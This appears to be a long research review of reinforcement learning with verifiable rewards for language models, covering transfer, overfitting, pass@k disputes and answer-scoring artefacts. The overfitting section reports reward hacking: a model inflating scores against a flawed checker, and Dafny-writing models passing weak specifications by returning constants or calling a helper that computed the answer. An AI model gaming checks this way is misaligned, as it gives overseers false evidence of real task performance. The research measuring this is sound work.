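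The training experiments don't depend on these cosines. In one, the researchers first trained the model without any unlearnable questions until it stopped improving, then added them. The model's success rate and quality of reasoning on those questions didn't improve, even though the first stage had greatly improved it on other questions. Validation accuracy fell when the second stage began.

In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote five similar problems for each unlearnable question, solvable by the same strategy, and also broke the question into subproblems. The model learned the subproblems faster than it had learned the original learnable questions, but adding either kind of problem barely helped with the unlearnable questions. The slight improvement after 60 steps was probably overfitting, because validation pass@1 had stopped rising much earlier and pass@16 was falling.

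Gradient similarity between a question and the problems written to resemble it was also low for unlearnable questions and much higher for learnable ones. Training a particular model on one question can therefore have little effect on how it answers another, even if the two would ordinarily be considered the same kind of task.

Further training before RLVR may change this. Chen and colleagues compared a Llama model with two versions that other researchers had trained on another 20 billion tokens. Hard questions had more similar gradients in both versions than in the original model. The comparison covered only gradients, so it doesn't show that the extra training makes unlearnable questions learnable. All the experiments used small models and mathematics questions.

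### Similar methods and similar gradients

If the gradient argument is right, training on one question should help with another when the same method works on both. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that gradients reflect the method of solution. The researchers wanted to reward correct responses whose reasoning resembles an expert's written solution, and needed a way to measure the resemblance without much computation.

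Zheng and colleagues' measure uses only the output layer, the last step before the model assigns probabilities to the next token. For any two tokens, the inner product of the output-layer gradients equals the similarity of the model's prediction errors multiplied by the similarity of its internal states, so both must be high for the gradients to align strongly. The measure compares a summary of each response rather than the full gradients. To compute it, they multiply each component of the internal state by its effect on the prediction error, average the results over the response, and take the cosine between that average and the same average for the expert's solution.

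They tested the measure on six problems that have more than one well-known solution. In one problem, an equilateral triangle has corners at (0, 0), (a, 11) and (b, 37), and one can find a and b by rotating complex numbers or by setting the distances between corners equal. The expert's solution used rotation. Correct responses that also used rotation had an average cosine of 0.52 with it, compared with 0.11 for those that used distances. Over all six problems, the averages were 0.45 for responses that used the expert's method and 0.13 for those that used a different one, and the two ranges didn't overlap.

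This is only indirect evidence about transfer, because each comparison is between two solutions to the same problem. These can share numbers and intermediate results as well as a method, while solutions to different problems may share only the method. Zheng and colleagues were also already rewarding the models for a high cosine with the expert's solution when the models produced these responses, which may have widened the gap. A direct test would compare solutions that use the same method on different problems, then check whether training on one problem improves success on the other.

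### Repeated training on 60 physics problems

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, came closer to such a test by training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics problems. This model writes long reasoning before it answers, and its responses could be up to about 12,000 tokens long. The ordinary run used an algorithm closely related to GRPO and lasted 60 updates, each on 96 problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

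On 87 hard held-out problems, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.26. Almost all of this gain came from more responses finishing within the token limit. The share that finished rose from 39% to 69%, while the average score of finished responses stayed at 0.38.

Yang explains this by dividing the update into a part that rewards finishing an answer and a part that rewards a finished answer for being correct. Finishing helps on every question, so the first part points in a similar direction for all of them and adds up across the batch. The second part adds up mainly when the same question is repeated, because what makes an answer correct differs between questions.

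Yang then did a new training run on only 60 of the 353 hard training problems, those the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts. The run used 64 rollouts per problem and returned to each problem about a dozen times. The solve rate on these 60 rose from 0.10 to 0.28, or to 0.31 when earlier successes were mixed back into the rollouts. The solve rate on the other 293 didn't improve. The held-out score was 0.329 after this run, compared with 0.324 for the ordinary run, both with a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

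The lack of change on the 293 problems is only weak evidence against transfer. The model had failed all 32 attempts at each of them, so its success rate on them was probably close to zero. The first-order formula multiplies every effect on a question by J(1 − J), where J is the success rate. At a success rate of 1% this factor is about 0.01, so even well-aligned gradients would produce little visible change. Yang's records for the trained problems fit this formula. Problems with one to six successes in eight attempts gained 16 to 18 points by the next visit, while those at the two extremes gained 5 and 2.

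The model had more room to improve on the held-out problems, but they came from another collection and mostly referred to figures that the model didn't see. Yang notes that the gains may have spread to problems that the model solves occasionally, which neither comparison would show.

In a variant of the experiment, when every rollout for a problem failed, Yang replaced some of them with correct solutions from a model that had received a hint. Success on problems that received these solutions early rose from 12% to 59%. But the model did 5.1 points worse on 371 training problems that didn't receive them, and the drop was about the same however closely those problems resembled the ones that did. The model's responses had also become about 15% longer, so more of them may have hit the token limit.

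### Easier twins of the hard problems

To make transfer easier to detect, Yang wrote twins for 160 hard training problems. Each twin is a new, much easier problem that requires the same physics and method as the original. In the second half of the ordinary run, the model earned some reward on 75 of the originals. If it had learned the methods for these 75, it should have improved more on their twins than on the twins of the other 85.

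| Problems | Solved | Finished | Correct when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 rewarded originals | 2% → 21% | 30% → 75% | 8% → 28% |
| Twins of these | 28% → 55% | 37% → 76% | 77% → 72% |
| 85 other originals | 1% → 2% | 38% → 75% | 2% → 3% |
| Twins of these | 36% → 54% | 45% → 78% | 81% → 69% |

The model finished more of its responses on every group of questions, even the originals that had earned no reward in the second half of the run. Accuracy on finished responses rose clearly only on the rewarded originals. It fell on the twins, perhaps because the model was now finishing harder problems that it had previously left incomplete.

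The twins of the rewarded problems gained 9.6 points more in average score, a measure Yang had chosen in advance (95% interval 0.8 to 18.2). Finishing accounts for 26% to 62% of this difference, depending on the run and on how the gain is divided, and the rest is mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A second planned measure, whether the model solved a twin at least once in eight attempts, showed a similar difference, but its interval included zero.

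The two groups of problems may also have differed from the start. A model that had never trained on these problems showed a difference of 3.5 points between the same groups of twins. Subtracting this leaves 6.1 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 14.9. Yang found no difference in accuracy between the groups on twins that the models finished almost every time both before and after training, but only 15 twins in one group and 27 in the other met this condition. Only 16 of the 60 repeatedly trained problems had twins, and repeated training did no better on those twins than the ordinary run.

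Yang concludes that the experiment doesn't show transfer of problem-specific knowledge but can't exclude partial transfer. The experiment used one model and one subject, with two runs of ordinary training and one of each variant. On the held-out set, it could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more. One of the released models in the same paper had trained for 3,000 steps, fifty times as many as in the experiment, and Yang leaves open whether training on that scale would transfer methods to new problems.

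## Experiments and training records on overfitting

When a run repeats the same questions many times, reward on them may keep rising after success on held-out questions has stopped improving or started to fall. This pattern can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### What each cause looks like in the curves

A model has memorised an answer if it succeeds on a training question but would fail on the same question with different numbers. Its sampling is over-sharpened if the model puts most of its probability on a few familiar solutions and no longer produces others. It exploits the checker if it gets rewards without doing the task. The learning signal is exhausted when, in nearly every group of rollouts, all the rollouts get the same reward.

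| Cause | Training reward | Validation results | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Rises | Pass@1 stays flat or falls | Change the numbers in training questions |
| Over-sharpened sampling | Rises | Pass@1 stays flat, pass@k falls | Sample many responses per question |
| Exploited checker | Rises | Measured reward often rises too | Score the responses with a stricter checker |
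| Exhausted signal | Flattens | Flattens | Count the unanimous groups |

Exploitation of the checker is the hardest to notice, because validation normally uses the same checker as training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this exploitation by training one model against several checkers for 150 steps and also scoring every response with an exact checker. Training on the exact checker's reward raised the true held-out score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. With one flawed checker, the measured score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

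In the same experiments, when the reward depended only on the final outcome, 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning signal. The true score ended at 0.714, about where it started.

### Thirteen passes through a Dafny dataset

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny programs for 618 tasks and validated it on 265 others. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it altered the specification or switched verification off.

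| Point in training | Passes through the data | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 0.022 |
| Step 430 (best validation) | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 (end) | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan interprets the last 70 steps as overfitting. That may be right, but the 4-point fall in validation score could easily be chance. Each validation score comes from one response to each of 265 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, and the fall is measured from step 430, which had the highest of about 100 scores. If the training figures come from the single batches at those steps, each covers only 16 tasks and could have a standard error of up to 12 points. Better evidence is that validation reward was lower than training reward on average over the whole run.

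Some of the large rise in reward before step 430 also came from the model exploiting weak specifications. Tan found this by reading the logged responses to five validation tasks. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The same exploits worked on held-out tasks with the same flaws, so training and validation reward rose together. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the reward came from such flaws.

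Tan then used a language model to rate tasks from a larger collection, and kept 1,149 that were not trivial and had reasonably faithful specifications. In a new run on these tasks, held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward fell over the same 30 steps, from 0.197 to 0.090. Memorisation would have kept training reward high, so the fall must have had another cause. Tan points out that filtering made the reward more faithful but also sparser, since most groups contain no success when tasks are this hard.

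Training on verified programs does not always end this way. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, reward and held-out success rose together. One run on repairing proof annotations raised the held-out success rate from 3.1% to 68.8% and was still improving when it ended. *PIPer* (2025), which trained a model to write scripts for setting up software projects, also found only a small gap between training and validation reward. However, a language model judged those scripts, and the reported curves cover only 45 steps.

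### Keeping only the main direction of the update

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked which part of a model's update raises its training reward. They treated the change to each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each with one input direction and one output direction. The largest of these is the rank-1 component.

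The researchers paused an otherwise ordinary GRPO run every 10 steps and computed each matrix's total change from the base model. They kept only the rank-1 component of each change, scaled it up to the size of the full change, added it to the base model and resumed training. They did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the number game Countdown and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. In both cases, the restricted run had clearly lower training reward than the ordinary run but only slightly lower test accuracy.

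Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded components raise reward on the training questions without helping much on new ones, and call this implicit reward overfitting. Their conclusion fits with Morris and colleagues' finding that updating 13 parameters can produce large gains on held-out questions.

But the experiment doesn't show that the ordinary run memorised its questions. During the first pass through a dataset, every training question is new to the model, so the training reward is a score on unseen questions. Any gap that appears during that pass must have a cause other than memorisation. One possible cause is a difference in sampling between training and testing. Sharpening raises the average reward of randomly sampled responses but may leave the most likely response unchanged, so it would have less effect on a test with less random sampling. Ye and colleagues themselves suggest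 that RLVR may optimise the sampling strategy too far.

The researchers advise against using the restriction as a remedy, because it damages other abilities. The restricted models scored much lower on a safety benchmark. When they extracted the rank-1 component once from released models, most scores for knowledge, safety and instruction following fell. Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO's instruction-following score, for example, fell from 53.4% to 46.7%. They infer that the discarded components preserve these abilities. The rescaling could also have caused the drops, because the rank-1 component is a small part of the update and scaling it to full size amplifies it considerably.

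### More training on questions already solved

In the overtraining study by Chen and colleagues, training success kept rising after epoch 5 while validation success levelled off. Over 20 epochs, the share of questions the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%, so by the end most of the training went to questions on which the model had little room to improve.

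Training on a question becomes wasteful much earlier for pass@256. If one in eight rollouts is correct, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that question can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it can make the model worse at other questions.

To test this, the researchers trained separate models, each on only the questions that currently had a given number of correct rollouts out of eight (0, 1, 4 or 8). Training on questions with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on questions with more successes tended to lower it. GRPO can't learn from a group of all-wrong responses because it compares each response to the rest of the group. These runs instead gave every wrong response a reward of −1, so the model learned to avoid its most common mistakes.

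Chen and colleagues also counted the questions that only the base model or only the final model solved. Of 265 held-out questions that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, the final model solved 38 at least once. Of 711 that the base model had solved at least once, the final model failed 152 completely. If no success probabilities had changed, there would have been about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses is real. The evidence for the gains is weaker, because the final model gave five or more correct responses on only 3 of the 38 newly solved questions, whereas the base model had done so on 32 of the 152 lost questions.

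The study tests three remedies: stopping early, ignoring questions that the model usually solves, and Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). BBG uses the number of correct rollouts to estimate how much an update on a question could still improve pass@16, and weights the question accordingly. Questions with no correct rollouts out of eight get about two thirds of the weight, and those with four or more get none. The results below are for OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems. All the models were trained with a reduced reward for correct responses.

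| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| 10 epochs | 37.3% | 74.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| 20 epochs, ignoring questions with 6 or more correct | 37.9% | 77.2% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% |

In these runs, pass@1 kept improving after epoch 5, by 2.2 points on OlympiadBench and by 2.5 and 2.9 on two other benchmarks, so the early plateau in pass@1 may depend on the training algorithm. The drop in pass@256 is more consistent. BBG avoided it on all four benchmarks, but ordinary GRPO had a higher pass@1 on each of them (39.6% on OlympiadBench), so it would be better for developers who need one good answer. All these results are from one 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per method.

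### Hard questions and forgetting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trace the problem to pretraining. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to rely on what it learned first. They argue that in RLVR this bias speeds up progress on questions the base model already handles well and slows progress on the rest.

They first tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, where they could control all of the training. They pretrained a small network on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then trained it using GRPO with a reward for naming the right digit. Pass@k eventually fell whether this second stage used mostly common digits, mostly rare ones or an even mixture. With mostly rare digits, it rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. Pass@k did not decline in networks that started from random weights.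 The network took longer to learn the rare digits when the pretraining data was more uneven.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different parts of the MATH training set for 512 steps. They ranked questions by how often an earlier RLVR-trained model solved them and dropped those it never solved. The table shows pass@128.

| Training questions | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
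|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on hard questions expands what the model can solve. Their results are stronger evidence that it avoids most of the losses from training on all questions. The model trained on hard questions solved about 7 more questions than the untrained model on OlympiadBench and one more on MATH-500, without repeated runs. In the same comparison with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@128 on OlympiadBench fell from 61.0% to 57.8% after training on hard questions and to 50.4% after training on all questions.

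When the Qwen run on hard questions continued to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell. Average accuracy on MATH-500 tended to fall too, as the model lost the ability to solve easy questions. But on questions the base model had never solved, pass@128 kept rising. Chance exaggerates this rise somewhat, because a question that starts with no successes can't get worse. Training only on hard questions may therefore need to stop early or include some easy questions.

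The study also bears on the gradient argument. If a model changes little during training, a linear approximation around the base model should predict its outputs. Nguyen and colleagues measured the error of this approximation by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The error was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four released models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of training. But if RLVR generally stays this close to linear, the alignment of two questions' gradients before training should remain informative for much of a run. The approximation began to break down during the long training run on hard questions.

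### Too few unseen videos

*Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (Umapathi, September 2026) describes a small project that trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about ten-minute videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger system's correct responses raised the model's accuracy on 70 held-out videos from 27.1% to 81.4%. Reinforcement learning, using GRPO with a binary reward, then produced no held-out gain that Umapathi could reproduce.

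Umapathi suspects a shortage of suitable questions. Only about 25 videos were both unseen and in-distribution. The model had already seen most of the in-distribution questions during fine-tuning, so Umapathi regards any reward gains on them as memorisation. Training on questions from other sources didn't transfer.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and Umapathi gives no reward curves for these runs. A lack of remaining training signal could explain the result equally well if the model already answered most training questions correctly. Random guessing also earns a reward a quarter of the time on questions with four options. The test could also have missed a moderate gain, since a score of 81.4% on 70 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

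### Traces of the training questions

If a model remembers particular questions from RLVR, it should respond to them differently than to new ones. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that a model's responses to the same question resembled each other more if it had trained on that question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, or about six passes through the data, and looked for three-word sequences that recurred across responses to one question. Between steps 50 and 200, the number of recurring sequences with mathematical content rose from 856 to 4,673 for training questions and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones.

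Their detection method samples 32 responses to a question and measures the edit distance from each response to the most similar other response, which is the share of the text that would have to change to make the two identical. The score is the average of the 10 smallest distances, and a low score suggests that the question was in the training set. Across eight models, the method gave a random training question a lower score than a random unseen question 70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best competing method achieved 60%.

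For four released models, the unseen questions came mostly from difficult competitions, so differences in difficulty may have helped the method. It also worked on four models deliberately trained on known logic puzzles using other researchers' procedure, with an average of 68%. The unseen puzzles in that test were newly generated. The method is too weak to identify individual questions reliably, but it can indicate whether a whole benchmark was in the training data.

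Rewording the training questions barely affected detection, which fell from 72% to 71% for one model, so what the model retains doesn't depend on the exact wording. It looks more like a habitual way of solving the problem than a stored answer, although the method can't rule out stored answers because it doesn't test whether success depends on the original numbers. Most of the narrowing also spreads to unseen questions, which gained about 2,600 recurring sequences, compared with about 3,800 for training questions.

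### Why one question can overfit so late

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that repetition alone does not cause overfitting. Even in the most repetitive case, training on a single question, responses to that question degenerated only after about 1,400 steps for one question and 1,800 for another. With 1,024 rollouts per step, that is well over a million responses to the same question, and test accuracy was still high at that point. In the run on 1,209 questions, by contrast, test performance stopped improving noticeably after step 1,000 and began to drop while training accuracy was still rising.

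A likely reason is that the model soon has little left to learn from a single easy question. It had no need to memorise an answer, and few groups still produced updates. A set of 1,209 questions always includes some that the model solves only occasionally. These continue to produce large updates, and some of the rare successes come from errors that happen to give the right answer or from tricks that work on only one question. Rewarding such responses raises training accuracy without improving performance on other questions.

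The number of passes through the data does not reliably predict when overfitting starts. Validation success levelled off after 5 passes in Chen and colleagues' main run and peaked after 11 in Tan's. Wang and colleagues' larger run had completed more than 100 passes by step 1,000. The drift penalty and entropy bonus that Wang and colleagues used may also have delayed overfitting. Chen and colleagues, Tan, and Nguyen and colleagues all trained without the drift penalty.

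## Comparisons of released models and gains that are not better reasoning

Many developers publish both a model trained with RLVR and the base model it came from. Anyone can test the two on the same questions, so these pairs provide evidence about training runs that few research groups could afford to repeat. The two models share their pretraining, so any real difference in their scores comes from what the developers did after it.

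The difference still has many possible causes. Released models differ in their training questions, algorithm, number of steps and token limit all at once, and nobody assigned these at random. Developers probably release the runs that went well. Many don't disclose all their training questions, which makes it hard to know whether a test question is new to the model. Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* compares twenty released models with their base models but doesn't check the test problems against any training set. The twenty come from only seven base models, and eight share the same one, so they provide far fewer than twenty independent results.

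### Finishing, reliability and reach

All seven base models already write long reasoning before they answer. A response that hits the token limit first counts as wrong, so

pass@1 = share of responses that finish × share of finished responses that are correct

Shan Yang uses this to split each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the change in the share of responses that finish, multiplied by the trained model's accuracy on finished responses.
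- Reliability is the base model's share of finished responses, multiplied by the change in accuracy on finished responses.
- Reach covers problems that only one of the models seems able to solve. A model leaves a problem unsolved if it finishes all eight sampled responses and all eight are wrong. Reach is what the trained model scores on problems the base model leaves unsolved, minus what the base model scores on problems the trained model leaves unsolved.

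The subtraction in reach corrects for chance, because either model can fail eight times in a row on a problem that it sometimes solves.

As an invented example, take 100 problems, of which the base model leaves 20 unsolved.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 20 unsolved problems | 0% | 10% |
| Responses finished on the other 80 | 50% | 75% |
| Correct when finished on the other 80 | 50% | 60% |
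| Pass@1 on all 100 | 20% | 38% |

Finishing contributes 0.25 × 0.60, or 15 points on the 80 problems and 12 points on all 100. Reliability contributes 0.50 × 0.10, or 5 points on the 80 and 4 on all 100. The trained model's successes on the 20 unsolved problems add 2 points. If the trained model solves none of ten other problems on which the base model scores 10%, it loses 1 point there, so reach is 2 − 1 = 1. Those ten problems already lower the trained model's accuracy on the 80, so reliability rises from 4 points to 5 to avoid counting the loss twice. The full gain is 12 + 5 + 1 = 18 points.

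The split between finishing and reliability is partly a convention. Multiplying the change in finishing by the base model's accuracy instead would attribute 10 points to finishing and 7 to reliability.

### What twenty released models gained

The twenty models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all were trained on mathematics. Shan Yang tested them on MATH-500 and on 300 physics problems at several token limits. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the base models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics responses and 56% to 90% of their MATH-500 responses. At these limits, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from changes in how many responses finished. This figure includes losses as well as gains, because some models had learned to write longer responses and did worse than their base models under a tight limit.

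The base models scored lower at these limits mainly because they ran out of tokens. On problems where training had made the models both finish more often and score higher at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on the same problems. On problems picked in the same way at 8,000 tokens, the base models rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens, just short of the trained models' 65%.

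A fairer comparison uses the token limit each model had during training. For four of the twenty, the base model often reached even that limit before finishing its answer. The table gives the average change in physics scores, in points.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose base model often hits the limit | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose base model finishes at least 93% of responses | +0.2 | +3.2 |
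| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reliability rose in all sixteen models whose base model had enough room to finish its responses. In the other four, splitting the gain into finishing and reliability hides some improvement, because the problems a model newly finishes are harder and lower its accuracy on finished responses. ProRL v2, one of the four, gained 20.3 points from finishing and seemed to lose 2.6 in reliability. On problems that both it and its base model nearly always finished, its reliability rose, adding 2.3 points to the score.

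Physics is a different subject from most of the training data. The most relevant test on new questions closer to the training set is a set of 276 recent contest problems in mathematics, some published after all the models were released. Where the base model finished at least 90% of its responses to these problems, changes in reliability raised the score by 8.1 points on average, while changes in how many responses finished lowered it by 1.1. This is good evidence of transfer within mathematics, since the gain didn't come from finishing more responses within the length limit. A strict answer checker may account for part of the gain. On physics, regrading the answers with a more lenient language model reduced the reliability gain by about 8%.

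Reach was small, at most 2.1 points on MATH-500, the contest problems and two physics sets, and it averaged 0.3 on the main physics set. Yang re-examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the base model solved 87 of them. In 22 others the difference disappeared when both models answered again, and in 9 the base model's answers were wrong only in form, which left 3 genuine cases. A check of 23 further cases, without resampling, found 2 more.

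The trained models also seem to have learned few new steps. For 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of its eight attempts, a language model compared a correct response from the trained model with a wrong one from the base model to find the step that made the difference. In 12 cases, the responses differed only in the form of the answer or in grading. In the rest, it labelled 26 steps as decisive, and all 26 appeared in the base model's responses. The base model had often written the right step even in its wrong responses, but did not carry it through to a correct answer.

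But the definition of reach is narrow. If the base model never solves a problem but leaves even one of its eight responses unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for models whose base had enough room and a third for the others. Counting them as unsolved by the base model would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, but no other model's reach would exceed 2.

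### The pass@k dispute

Eight attempts are a weak test of what a base model can do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 1,024 and compared released RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In all three areas, the trained model was ahead at pass@1, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at pass@128.

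A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics question by luck if it has many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the working for GSM8K questions that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already produce, but narrows the range of questions it can solve. Imitating a stronger model's solutions could widen that range.

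Another result fits this view. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of each response raised the base model Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for its RL-trained counterpart.

The rise in pass@1 is still real transfer. If a model's success on a new question goes from 2% to 60%, training on other questions has helped, even though the base model would also have solved it given enough attempts. The crossover is also evidence of negative transfer. If the model can no longer solve some test questions that weren't in the training set, training on other questions must have caused the loss.

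ProRL takes the opposing view that prolonged training on varied tasks widens the set of problems a model can solve. The project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, later extended to 3,000, on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following.

### How solid the crossovers are

The statistician Chen Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested many of the models in this dispute. Scores for neighbouring values of k come from the same responses, so they are almost perfectly correlated, and error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead required simultaneous evidence that the trained model is better at some number of attempts and worse at some larger number.

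The curves of all four retested models that Yue and colleagues had used visibly crossed those of their base models, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one crossing met the criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. The crossings may still be real, because 1,000 questions are often too few to detect a loss of one or two points. More questions would help more than more attempts at each question. In simulations of one comparison, about a million responses were enough to detect the loss 88% of the time when spread over 4,000 questions, but only 49% when spread over 1,000.

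The token limit can also create or hide a crossover. Yang tested the model DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 questions under three limits:

| Token limit | Responses cut off, base | Responses cut off, trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible crossing, not significant |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Significant crossing |

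At the lowest token limit, the base model's score understated what it could solve. On programming questions, a limit of 2,000 tokens disadvantaged the trained models instead. It cut off their responses more often than the base model's, and they scored below the base model at every number of attempts.

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that weren't in DeepScaleR's training set, raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and sampled 128 responses per problem. In the table, "newly solved" problems are those the base model never solved and the trained model solved at least once, and "lost" problems are the reverse. The newly solved counts are calculated from the published differences.

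| Trained model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | 21 | 22 |

The two smaller models fell significantly behind their base models, with the crossover somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The two larger models never fell significantly behind theirs. So the pattern Yue and colleagues found occurs in some models but isn't a general result of RLVR. In both cases, the gain in pass@1 is several times larger than the gain or loss at pass@128.

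The losses are hard to undo. Yang took some of the problems that ProRL-1.5B had lost the ability to solve and gave the model the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. ProRL-1.5B never succeeded when given the first 128 tokens, and it succeeded in 17% of attempts when given 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution. Some responses reached the decisive step, then expressed doubt about it and returned to the model's usual wrong answer.

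Comparing released models can't show which part of the training causes such losses, so Yang also trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four with GRPO for 100 updates and one with supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem, and after 4,096 attempts they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. The crossing was significant for only one of the four. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended with 24 more problems solved. However, its pass@1 rose by only 12 points, compared with 23 for the GRPO model with the significant crossing.

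### Whether longer training widens the solvable set

In Yang's clean test, ProRL-1.5B solved fewer competition problems within 128 attempts than its base model. This is evidence against the claim that training widened the range of mathematics problems the model can solve, but its developers also make that claim about puzzles and other tasks, which the test left out. On physics, ProRL v2 produced two of the five genuine new solutions that Shan Yang found among all twenty models. Across the models with a known number of training steps, longer training hardly correlated with solving more problems that the base model couldn't.

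Others still disagree about whether training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when the training follows a curriculum. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a long run because its trained model solved 19 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while the base model solved 20. A difference of one problem is not evidence of a loss. It is more relevant that the trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed to solve, but the team had not tried ProRL's method.

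Liu (2026) argues on theoretical grounds, in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, that losses are unavoidable. Liu models training as a shift of probability between strategies that all questions share, much like the earlier example with two methods. If each strategy solves some questions that no other strategy solves, every gain in pass@1 lowers success on at least one question, because probability added to one strategy has to come from another.

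Suppose strategy A always solves three quarters of the questions but never the rest, strategy B always solves the rest but none of the others, and the model chooses each strategy half the time. Pass@1 is 50% and pass@8 is 99.6%. If training raises the probability of choosing A to 90%, pass@1 rises to 70%, but pass@8 falls to 89% because each attempt at a question that needs B now has only a 10% chance of success.

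Liu also proves that if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every question, training can improve pass@1 without any loss. More importantly, Liu's model assumes that each strategy's success rate never changes and that the choice of strategy can't depend on the question. Under the first assumption, training can't improve how well a known method is executed, which is probably much of what Shan Yang measured as reliability. The theorem explains how a crossover can happen, but it doesn't settle whether RLVR must cause one. AceReason-7B gained at pass@1 and showed no loss at pass@128.

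Part of the disagreement is about what "able to solve" means. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that success within many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model can do. If a base model solves a question once in a million attempts, the question looks impossible in a test of 1,024 attempts, and nobody would say the model can solve it in practice. If RLVR raised that rate to one half, the result could be called either a new ability or a sharpened old one.

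### Answers that the scoring program misses

A score can also rise because the model states the same answer in a different place. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training, the model ends its response with the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

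On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, RLVR raised the score from that program by 30.6 points. Lyu wrote another program that accepts an answer in a box or in the text, and with it the gain on the same responses was 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points came from better answer formatting.

Even 9.8 is probably too high. A third program, from the public Qwen2.5-Math code, recognised some of the base model's answers that Lyu's had missed and measured a gain of only 1.0. A fourth looked for a line beginning with "Answer:", which the prompts hadn't asked for, and measured a loss of 1.8. Across the study's models and benchmarks, the highest and lowest gains that different programs gave for the same responses typically differed by 15 points.

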